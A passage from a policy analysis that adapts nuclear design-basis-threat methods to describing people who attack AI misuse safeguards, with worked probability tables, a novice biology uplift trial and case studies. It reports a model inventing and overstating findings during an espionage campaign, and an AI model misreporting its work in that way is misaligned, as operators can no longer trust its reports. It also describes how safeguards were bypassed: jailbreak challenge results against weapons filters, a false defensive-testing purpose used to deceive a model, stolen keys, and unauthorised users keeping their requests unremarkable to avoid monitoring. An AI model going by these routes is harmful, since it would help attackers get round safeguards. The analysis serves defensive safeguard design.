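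Access can also change whether a safeguard is sufficient, even when expertise stays the same. If the developer's limit were 1 percentage point, the safeguards would be sufficient against the expert with an ordinary account but far too weak against the same expert with an exempt one.

Which of the two people is the larger problem depends on how good the safeguards are. The expert with an ordinary account becomes the larger problem again if the chance of getting past the full safeguards rises above 18 per cent. AISI's testers got past the safeguards on several models in hours, and for a model like that, the ranking by expertise would be right.

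Better-defended systems may fall on the other side of the line. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past an early version of its filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them, or 1.2 per cent, got past them on all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. Many of the others may have lost interest, so a determined expert's chance of success is probably higher than 1.2 per cent.

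The answers obtained this way were also worse. Averaged over the eight questions, Anthropic's graders gave successful bypasses 4.8 points for detail, against 7.0 for a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Part of that gap arose because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score. A user exempt from the filters doesn't have to spend the 50 hours and gets answers that the filters haven't made worse.

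One objection is that developers do not give exempt accounts to malicious novices. If a malicious novice had only a 10 per cent chance of getting one, the model would add about 0.2 percentage points on average, less than it adds for the expert. It would add more for the novice than for the expert only if that chance exceeded about 27 per cent. Good vetting can therefore make the ranking by expertise correct again, but only because it blocks malicious novices in place of the filter. The developer then needs to know who could defeat the vetting by forging documents, stealing a key or bribing a colleague, and a description of the attacker's scientific training won't help with that.

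### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to selected organisations because it was good at finding software vulnerabilities. In April 2026, people without permission were reported to be using it. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* describes a group interested in unreleased models that relied on one person who had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for a third-party company. The group had reportedly used other unreleased Anthropic models before and was using Mythos regularly.

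Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment. The group claimed to have no interest in causing harm. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group had asked the model only for simple things such as websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. Both articles draw on the same Bloomberg report, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other.

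If the report is accurate, the contractor's worker was an active, non-violent insider in the IAEA's terms, since the definition covers intentional unauthorised acts whatever the motive. The others got access to a restricted model without having to get past any refusals. Their requests were harmless, and monitoring designed to detect dangerous questions won't necessarily detect an unauthorised user asking harmless ones. The same people could have asked something dangerous later.

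The case concerns access to a restricted model, and nobody has reported that the group caused any damage. It is weak evidence of how often contractors will do this, but it shows that a restricted release can depend on the honesty of someone who works for neither the developer nor an approved customer.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case.

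According to the FBI, Bruce Ivins, acting alone and with authorised access, carried out a deadly anthrax attack, something Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had failed to do. Ivins had access to the material, authority to work with it and knowledge of the laboratory. He also helped to analyse the letters early in the investigation, which illustrates the IAEA's warning that a responder may be the adversary.

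Ivins was also an expert, so the case can't show that access would have been enough without expertise. But it does show the limits of checking identity, because a passport and proof of employment would have confirmed that he was who he claimed to be. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists reviewed his records with a court's permission and concluded in 2011 that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from his security clearance if the army had known about it.

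The scientific evidence against Ivins is weaker than the FBI's conclusion suggests. In *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011), a committee of the National Academies found that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with a flask in Ivins's charge but did not prove the link, and the committee thought the Justice Department had overstated its strength. The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how much time or skill the sender had needed. It did not consider whether Ivins was guilty, which investigators had judged partly on other evidence.

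Even if the FBI was wrong about Ivins, the case is probably still evidence about access, because only a limited number of research laboratories held the strain used in the letters. The doubt about skill matters more here, because skill is the attribute that AI developers describe most carefully, and the evidence could not settle it in the best-known biological attack by a suspected insider.

### Insiders in the developers' frameworks

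Developers such as Meta and Google DeepMind write about insiders mainly as people who might steal a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Theft is also relevant to misuse, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stopped requiring its security standard for that level of model to withstand "sophisticated insiders", roughly the employees who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request it. The standard still had to withstand employees without such access. The change excluded the people with the greatest opportunity, which is the reverse of the IAEA's advice to check staff more thoroughly the more access they have.

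The safeguards report that Anthropic published the same month does cover one kind of inside access in connection with weapons. It lists seven ways an attacker might get sustained help, including abuse of a trusted user's exemption, either by someone who obtains approval or by someone who steals an approved customer's key. Anthropic judged this unlikely because it vets exempt users, monitors what they do and watches for leaked keys. Two other routes on the list involve stolen weights. None of the seven involves an employee who puts questions to an unfiltered model or quietly exempts an accomplice.

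Under the standard for exemptions in the policy then in force, Anthropic had to show that its alternative controls gave as much assurance as the safeguards they replaced. The published report gives hours, success rates and numbers of testers for the filters, but for the vetting it doesn't say how many users are exempt, how many applicants the company turned away or whether anyone had tried to deceive the reviewers. The company documented internally how models in partners' environments met the standard and withheld the details as confidential. Outsiders therefore can't compare the vetting with the filters.

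Anthropic's July 2026 policy still leaves malicious employees out of its biological thresholds. A model could therefore be capable of helping a graduate build a weapon without the company's fullest description of an insider applying.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to treating authorised users as a misuse problem, because it lets a developer claim that the people with access won't misuse the model. The Next Web argues that the framework governs capability and "does not govern who gets the keys", which overlooks that claim but is true of the ratings. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the more permissive version for vetted defenders, as High, so the rating alone doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a request from one that answers it.

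## Weapons and their AI equivalents

Someone who cannot get past one model's safeguards can try another model, so the effect of a refusal depends on what else the person can use. Nuclear regulators face the same problem with armed raids, which is why they list the weapons, explosives, tools and vehicles attackers might have.

Each item sets a requirement for one part of the defence. The weight of a vehicle determines how strong the gate must be, the size of a bomb determines how far the gate must be from the building, and the attackers' tools determine how long a door will hold. If the last door holds for ten minutes against hand tools and two against power tools, guards who arrive five minutes after the door alarm sounds will be in time only against hand tools, however skilled the attackers are.

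On the IAEA form, the authority can choose hand tools, power tools and tools available on the site, since attackers don't need to bring what they can find there. The cyber rows list standard software, malware and tools the attackers wrote themselves separately. The guide's factors for judging whether an attack is feasible include the amount and sophistication of the tools it needs and, separately, the attackers' skills.

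### What a safeguard attacker brings

For AI misuse, the equipment that matters is mostly whatever replaces the safeguarded model's help or makes that help usable, since rifles and trucks don't affect whether a model refuses a request.

| What the attacker brings | Nearest nuclear attribute | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models and specialised software | tools | can supply steps that the protected model refuses |
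| Computing power | tools | runs open-weight models; can automate the search for a bypass |
| Laboratory access | tools | lets the attacker act on the answers |
| Money | funding | buys the other three, as well as staff and accounts in bulk |

Where the frameworks mention an actor's resources at all, that one word has to cover all of this.

### A project with five steps

Withholding help from someone is useful only if they can't get equally good help elsewhere. In a hypothetical harmful project, a person must complete five steps. They have a 90 per cent chance of completing each of steps 1 and 5 without help from any model. At each of steps 2, 3 and 4, the chance is 10 per cent without help, 50 per cent with an outside tool that covers the step and 80 per cent with the protected model.

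If the protected model has no filter, the chance of completing the whole project is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 41 per cent. The table shows the chance with three filters, assuming each filter works perfectly and the person uses the best help available at every step.

| Steps that outside tools cover | Filter on step 3 only | Filter on step 4 only | Filter on steps 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
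| none | 5.2% | 5.2% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 26% | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 26% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 26% | 26% | 10% |

A filter on step 3 alone works quite well until an outside tool covers that step. The person's chance of success then rises fivefold, although neither the filter nor their skill has changed. If the outside tool were as good as the protected model, the filter would have no effect. The developer could bring the chance of success back down to 5.2 per cent by moving the filter to step 4, but only if it knew that the outside tool existed.

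Once outside tools cover steps 2 and 3, success depends mostly on step 4. With all three steps filtered, the chance of success is 2 per cent. A bypass that works only for step 2 raises it to about 3 per cent, and one that works only for step 4 to 16 per cent. A developer that judges its filters by their average success rate would count the two bypasses as equally serious.

Laboratory access affects the chance of success at step 5. If a person without a laboratory had a 9 per cent chance at that step instead of 90, every figure in the table would fall to a tenth of its value. Suppose the developer's limit is 1 per cent and the attacker has no outside tools. The filter on step 3 would then be good enough against someone without a laboratory (0.5 per cent) but not against an equally skilled person with one (5.2 per cent), and the developer usually can't tell which of them is asking.

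The broad filter performs best in every row of the table, but it also refuses the most legitimate questions. In its guidance on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum suggests a compromise in which developers identify the steps that are the biggest obstacles for attackers and direct their safety resources there. It also wants developers to keep updating their assumptions. This matters because, as the table shows, the biggest obstacle changes as outside tools improve.

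A nuclear site needs stronger walls when attackers get better tools, but an AI developer whose attackers get better outside models may need a stronger filter, a filter on a different step, or no filter on the current step.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are the most important outside tool, because anyone can run them without the developer's monitoring and can often remove their refusals. The protection from a closed model's safeguards depends partly on how far open models lag behind it in capability.

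Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points on the index (90 per cent interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

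The four-month lag depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the best estimate of the open-weight model's score had to be higher, the lag would be six months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills alone. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests in simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On these tests, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured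 lags of six to ten months.

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, generous rule | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's index, strict rule | 6 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | just under 7 months |

The true gap in general capability may be wider than Epoch AI's index suggests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months. It cautions that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside providers that may degrade their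 performance. The lag also varies by task, and was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

AISI used only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders, so it treats the comparison based on them as weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Refusals hardly hindered its tests of these models.

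A four-month lag also doesn't mean that open-weight models will match today's best closed model in four months. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. In a later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, the open-weight Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

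None of these measures covers help with biological weapons, and AISI says that its cyber results do not carry over to other capabilities. The nearest evidence, from August 2025, comes from the OpenAI tests of laboratory knowledge mentioned earlier. Zhang reports that OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, so there was almost no lag on that narrow test.

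For the five-step project, the developer would need to know the lag at each step, which an average over dozens of benchmarks can't show. Open-weight models might match the protected model on step 2 the day it is released and still be no use for step 4 a year later. The developer could measure the lag by running its tests for each step on the best open-weight models as well as its own, and repeating them whenever a stronger open-weight model appears.

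### The tools a framework assumes

Developers measure uplift against a baseline, the tools an actor would have without the model, but these baselines differ widely. OpenAI's baseline is 2021 tools and Anthropic's is 2023 models, both of which are fixed. Amazon's cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, requires uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so its baseline moves as public tools improve. Zhang points out that claims about added risk are hard to interpret without a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

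Measuring each new model against the best public tool at the time can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose ten developers release open-weight models one after another, and each model adds four percentage points to a novice's chance of success over that baseline. Each release stays within a five-point limit, but together they add forty points.

A fixed baseline avoids this, because it counts all forty points. But it can overstate what a safeguard achieves. In the five-step project, the unfiltered model raises the chance of success from 0.08 per cent without outside tools to 41 per cent. If attackers already have an open-weight model that is just as good, a filter on all three middle steps still leaves the chance at 41 per cent, so it would inconvenience legitimate users without reducing risk.

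A developer needs both baselines. The fixed baseline suits the capability threshold, which concerns how dangerous the model's help is. The baseline of tools attackers have now suits the design of safeguards, because those tools determine which steps are still worth withholding.

Safeguards also have to work against tools that do not exist yet. The IAEA suggests that a state planning a new facility may design it for stronger attackers than its current assessment describes, because later upgrades can be expensive. The developer of an open-weight model has a stronger reason to do the same, since it can't upgrade downloaded copies. If its model is the only tool that covers step 4, the release may look harmless until someone else publishes a model that covers steps 2 and 3.

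### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers who run uplift experiments have to decide what tools their participants get, and every other detail an attacker description might leave open. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using materials chosen to be safe. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

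The trial's main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

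The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they devised after the trial and estimated that AI models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

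Besides "novice", the trial had to settle at least seven other things:

| Attribute | What the trial fixed | How a real attacker might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques | may recruit a specialist |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks; no study outside them | may have months or years |
| Attempts | unlimited | may run out of materials |
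| Group size | one person; messaging and email blocked | may work in a team |
| Laboratory | fully equipped, with safety training | may have to build one |
| Materials | supplied, though participants had to choose the right ones | must obtain them |
| Pay | hourly, plus a bonus for completing the study | may have to pay their own way |
| AI models | mid-2025 models from three developers, with safety filters off | may have newer models, with filters on |

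Some of these conditions made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through. Other conditions made it harder, since participants couldn't ask a friend or read up in the evening and had at most 156 hours in total. The result doesn't show whether a novice with a year and two colleagues but no laboratory would do better or worse.

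The result also depends on the task. AI models made novices about four times as accurate in the written biosecurity tests described earlier, but Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many novices completed the core laboratory work. A framework that specifies only a "novice" would fit both experiments, so a developer could cite whichever result it preferred.

Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested are now more than a year old, and the paper mentions newer ones specialised for biology that make fewer errors. Most participants may also not have known how to get good answers, although those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over its design.

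### How far money can buy skill

The trial supplied several things that a well-funded attacker would buy, including equipment and materials for all 153 participants and full access to AI models for half of them. Only nine participants completed the core tasks. Because everyone had the same laboratory, the trial can't show how much the equipment helped, but equipment and paid time did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

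Money can also hire someone who is already competent, which the trial didn't test. For work on a weapon, the obstacle is probably finding a specialist who will agree and keep quiet. Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars but never filled its gap in bacteriology. Hiring someone to bypass safeguards may be easier, because that person needs no laboratory and might not know what the bypass is for. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, a 500-hour search for a bypass would cost $100,000, which is far too much for most students but not for a cult like Aum.

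Open-weight models cost less to run than closed ones. AISI's longest runs on simulated networks each used up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even a poorly funded attacker can afford these outside tools, so a developer shouldn't assume that only a "well-resourced" one has them.

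Funding matters more for people and laboratories, but the frameworks give little detail about attackers who can afford them. The Frontier Model Forum observes that its members' cyber thresholds generally don't address how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use a model, although such groups could do the greatest harm. Microsoft's highest threshold does include such an actor. The Forum adds that these groups may gain less from AI at first, since they already have much of what it offers.

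A tester wouldn't learn much from an attacker's budget alone. An attacker with $1 million could spend it on computing, a laboratory or three specialists for a year, and each choice would test a different safeguard. Computing allows automated attempts that a filter has to withstand, and a laboratory makes answers about practical work more dangerous. Specialists may already know the steps that the filter withholds. A developer could therefore learn more by describing what the attacker has bought, while checking that one attacker could plausibly afford all of it.

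## Tactics, motivation and willingness to be caught

Two attackers with the same skill, money and tools may behave very differently if only one of them cares about getting away afterwards. Nuclear regulators cover this difference under tactics, motivation and dedication.

### Force, stealth, deception and diversion

The US sabotage rule lists violent assault, stealth and deceptive actions, and since 2007 it has named diversion as a kind of deception. Each tactic affects a different part of the race between attackers and guards. The guards' response time R must be shorter than T − t where, as before, T is the length of the attackers' whole task and t is the moment of the alarm.

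| Tactic | What the attackers do | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Force | break through barriers and fight guards | shortens T |
| Stealth | avoid sensors and patrols | delays t |
| Deception | trick staff or systems into letting them in | delays t, or prevents the alarm |
| Diversion | draw guards to the wrong place | lengthens R |

In the earlier training example, a thief needed 130 seconds and the guards needed 50, so the alarm had to come within 80 seconds. A diversion that delayed the guards by another 40 seconds would cut that limit to 40 seconds.

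Attackers can combine tactics, as in the IAEA's example of an armed intrusion with electronically falsified access credentials. They may also arrive as part of an emergency response. One commenter wanted the US rule's insider provision to cover first responders and National Guard troops. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused because they don't belong to the plant's workforce, but added that an adversary who had infiltrated a responding organisation would count as an external attacker, whom it considers already covered by the rule's wording on deception.

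Force has no obvious counterpart in attacks on AI safeguards. Stealth means keeping requests unremarkable, as the unauthorised users of Mythos Preview reportedly did. Diversion would mean keeping human reviewers busy with something else. Deception is probably the most important of the four tactics, because much of the information a model has about its user comes from the user.

### The 2007 words on suicide attackers

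The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required the Commission to consider twelve factors, including the potential for suicide attacks, when it revised its design basis threats. In 2004, the advocacy group Committee to Bridge the Gap had petitioned for a threat that matched the attackers of 11 September 2001 in several respects, including their willingness to die. In response, the Commission added the words "willing to kill or be killed".

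The Commission's explanation isn't entirely consistent. It claims to have always assumed that attackers were willing to kill or be killed, but it also lists an increased willingness to do so among the changes that followed the September attacks. The new wording may only have recorded an existing assumption, in which case plants would not have needed stronger defences to meet it. The Commission recorded no public comments on suicide attacks.

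Willingness to die can still change what a defence must withstand. If the thief's return journey takes 50 of the 130 seconds, a saboteur with the same skill who never intends to leave needs only 80 seconds, provided the sabotage takes no longer than the theft. The alarm must come within the first 30 seconds instead of the first 80. Such an attacker may also keep going when the guards open fire.

The IAEA's form has separate rows for willingness to kill and willingness to die, since a robber may be ready to shoot a guard but still want to live. Attackers who send requests to a model risk no one's life at that stage, but they do risk losing an account, being identified and going to prison. The nearest AI equivalent is therefore willingness to be caught, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta leave out of their descriptions of people who attack safeguards.

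### Safeguards that rely on deterrence

Nuclear security measures can deter, detect, delay or respond to an attack. Unlike the others, deterrence works by influencing the attacker's decision, so it depends on what the attacker wants and fears. Several AI safeguards combine deterrence with an effect that doesn't depend on motive.

| Safeguard | Effect on any user | Extra effect on a user who fears the consequences |
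|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | withhold the answer | little or none |
| Account closure | ends access until the user finds another account | discourages users who want to keep the account |
| Identity checks | shut out users who cannot pass | discourage users who could pass but want to stay anonymous |
| Referral to police | prevents the harm if an arrest comes in time | discourages users who fear prison |

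Suppose 1,000 profit-seeking criminals and 1,000 people indifferent to arrest want the same prohibited help. All are equally skilled and could pass an identity check under their own names. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Stage | Criminals remaining | Indifferent people remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Want the help | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agree to identify themselves (30% of criminals, all of the others) | 300 | 1,000 |
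| Get the help before the account closes (10% of each group) | 30 | 100 |
| Continue after learning that police have their names (a third of criminals, all of the others) | 10 | 100 |
| Cause harm before police arrest them (half of each group) | 5 | 50 |

The filter and the arrests reduce both groups by the same proportion, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from deterrence. If the developer would accept harm from at most 1 per cent of those who want the help, these safeguards would be enough against the criminals (0.5 per cent) but not against the others (5 per cent). To meet that limit for the others, the filter would have to let through 2 per cent of them instead of 10, or police would have to arrest nine in ten in time instead of half.

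Testing a filter reveals almost nothing about deterrence. Professional testers have permission to attack the safeguards and don't expect to be arrested, so their results can't account for the 700 criminals who never sent a request. A developer could count the applicants who drop out when it introduces an identity check, but that figure would also include people who left to protect their privacy.

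The number of closed accounts doesn't measure deterrence either. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The total gives some idea of how often the company closes accounts, but not of how many banned users gave up, returned under another name or switched to an open-weight model.

Few attackers are likely to be as indifferent as the second group. Someone who accepts prison after an attack still has to stay free until then, so they may avoid an identity check. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders were willing to have people killed, but they dismantled their weapons facilities in 1990 because they feared a raid. A description of the attacker would therefore need to specify whether they accept being identified before the attack or only after it.

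AI may also make criminals harder to deter. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* suggests that future AI systems may help attackers avoid detection by law enforcement. Criminals who expected that help to work would have less reason to fear arrest, and would behave more like attackers who are indifferent to being caught, even if their motives hadn't changed.

### False identities and false purposes

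An identity check deters people only if they believe it will lead back to them, and criminals can make that less likely by using stolen accounts. Suppose that half of the 700 who turned back at the identity check in the example obtained such accounts. About 35 of them would get the help, and reporting the account's owner to the police would not frighten them. If police traced only one in ten of those 35 in time, about 32 would cause harm. With the five who used their own names, the criminals' total would be about 37, not far below the 50 for the indifferent group.

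Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion collective, stole AI access keys during their intrusions and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the identity behind such a key would have led to the customer it was stolen from.

Even a genuine identity may be misleading. One attacker in the same report claimed that two of the firms it extorted had paid it bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000. If the claim is true, the attacker had a record of legitimate security work, which is part of what Anthropic asks for at its Red Team Access level.

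A false purpose is harder to detect than a false name, because a document can't prove what someone intends to do. This difficulty arose in the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The operators told the model they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests.

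A penetration tester and an intruder may ask for the same work. The difference is whether the system's owner has given permission, which a model usually can't check from within a conversation. It could refuse everyone, including legitimate testers, or accept a claim of permission and rely on a later safeguard. In the GTG-1002 case that safeguard was monitoring, and Anthropic reports that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Monitoring caught the attackers after the model had wrongly accepted their stated purpose, but Anthropic confirmed that a handful of intrusions had already succeeded.

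Critics of Anthropic's account object that outsiders can check little of it. The report names no victims, gives no technical indicators that other defenders could search their networks for, and does not present the evidence for blaming the Chinese state. Its most striking figure, that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, is Anthropic's own estimate from the pace and volume of requests. Anthropic also ends the report by arguing that the abilities the attackers used make Claude crucial for defence, a conclusion that favours its own product.

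Anthropic also reports that during the campaign Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. In its 2026 report, Anthropic more cautiously calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored".

These doubts affect some conclusions more than others. The false purpose that the operators gave the model is the best-supported part of the account, because Anthropic could see what users typed, and it would matter just as much if the operators were ordinary criminals. The doubts about attribution matter more for conclusions about deterrence. Operators whose own government protects them have little to fear from a report to foreign police, even if they want to avoid prison. If Anthropic is right about who they were, an attacker can be as hard to deter as a fanatic just by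 working from a safe country.

### Motivation and the number of attempts

Motivation also affects how many people attempt misuse. *Going Viral*, an analysis from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, follows the usual practice of treating a threat as a combination of intent and capability. A filter works about equally well against attackers with the same expertise, whatever their motive, so motivation changes the total risk mainly by changing the number of attempts. When the safeguards are identity checks and referral to police, motivation also changes how well they work.

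In paragraph 6.12, the IAEA warns against excluding a highly capable adversary solely because it appears to lack a motive. A developer would ignore this warning if it relaxed its filters for a kind of help because no capable group appeared to want it. Analysts should check the evidence and ask whether the perceived motive fits the consequences of an attack. The IAEA also suggests considering a design basis threat for less dangerous material if the assessment finds a highly capable adversary whose intentions are unknown.

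The same caution makes sense for AI. A ransomware gang has nothing to gain from an epidemic, but it might sell a bypass to someone who wants to cause one, and the developer will probably have poor evidence about both. Anthropic also found that the sophistication of a cyber operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, after seeing a lone hacktivist, profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator each run campaigns against many victims. It chose those cases because they were notable, so they may not be typical of misuse.

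In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) use a model of actors' numbers and abilities to ask whether a few powerful actors, such as governments, or many weak ones pose the greater danger of biological attack. In their model, an actor must complete a chain of N steps to cause a biological event. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises the chain as starting with a malicious, misguided or irresponsible intention, then running through an idea, biological data and a live organism to the organism's release.

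The model makes two main assumptions. The chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, so very weak actors almost always fail, very powerful ones almost always succeed, and the chance rises steeply in between. The number of actors follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and powerful ones very rare. Under these assumptions, a powerful actor is the likely perpetrator of an attack, but as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

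A simplified version with two kinds of actor shows why. If an actor has the same chance p at every step, the chance of completing the chain is pᴺ. The expected number of successful attacks from each group is then:

number of actors × share willing to try × pᴺ

Sandberg and Nelson's two curves describe actors' ability and numbers. They treat willingness separately, as the intention that starts the chain of steps to an attack. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors with a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at each step and ten powerful ones with a 90 per cent chance. The table gives the weak actors' share of successful attacks under two assumptions about willingness.

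| Steps in the chain | Both groups equally willing | Powerful actors a tenth as willing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 80% | 98% |
| 7 | 31% | 82% |
| 10 | 2% | 14% |

Sandberg and Nelson ask whether powerful or weak actors cause most attacks. When an attack takes seven steps, the answer depends on willingness. Powerful actors cause most attacks if they are as willing as everyone else, but weak actors do if powerful actors hold back because they have more to lose. With three or ten steps, the difference in willingness doesn't change which group causes more attacks. A model that completes a step for the user has much the same effect as removing that step, so it raises the share of attacks that come from weak actors.

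The result can reverse when steps differ in difficulty. Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest step is the main limit on actors. Suppose that in the simplified version, with five steps and equal willingness, one step is much harder, so that weak actors have a 1 per cent chance of completing it and powerful actors 50 per cent. The weak actors' share then falls from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Montague (2023), replying to Sandberg and Nelson, also stresses that one very hard step might overturn their conclusion. Montague takes that conclusion to be that weak actors as a class are the greater danger, but Sandberg and Nelson claim this in their abstract only for short chains.

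There is little evidence for any particular level of willingness. *Going Viral* draws on a database that contained 107 bioterrorist incidents when last updated in 2017, and calls the record relatively meagre. GovAI's six-parameter model divides bioterrorism into stages and combines case studies with a forecasting survey and expert interviews. Where an event has no precedent, GovAI looks for comparable events in other fields. These methods are sensible for something so rare, but a developer using the results would still be relying heavily on judgement about who wants to attack.

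That judgement affects which answers a filter should withhold. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, people can share easily discovered information widely if they expect only a few highly sophisticated bad actors, who probably know it already or could find it themselves. Publicising the same information can be risky if they expect many unsophisticated actors. A developer worried mainly about a few state programmes could leave basic questions unfiltered and concentrate on the hardest steps. If thousands of unskilled people are willing to try, it may also have to withhold some easier material, and so refuse more students.

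## Fuller attacker profiles and the objections to them

Some published schemes describe attackers by more than expertise. Zhang's is the closest to a design basis threat for AI misuse. It has a separate scale for each of six attributes, and an evaluator builds a profile by choosing one tier, or a range of tiers, on every scale.

### Zhang's six attributes

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
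|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | basic, intermediate, advanced, expert, pioneer |
| Prior domain knowledge (for example, of biology) | uninformed, aware, educated, skilled, authoritative |
| Organisational capacity | siloed, group, specialized, structured, institutional |
| Operational infrastructure | general, privileged, dedicated, extensive |
| Financial capacity | under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
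| Time horizon | under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

The tiers can be combined into 12,500 profiles. The money tiers are based on what real attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme cost about $69 million. Zhang has few cases that expensive and calls the top tier preliminary.

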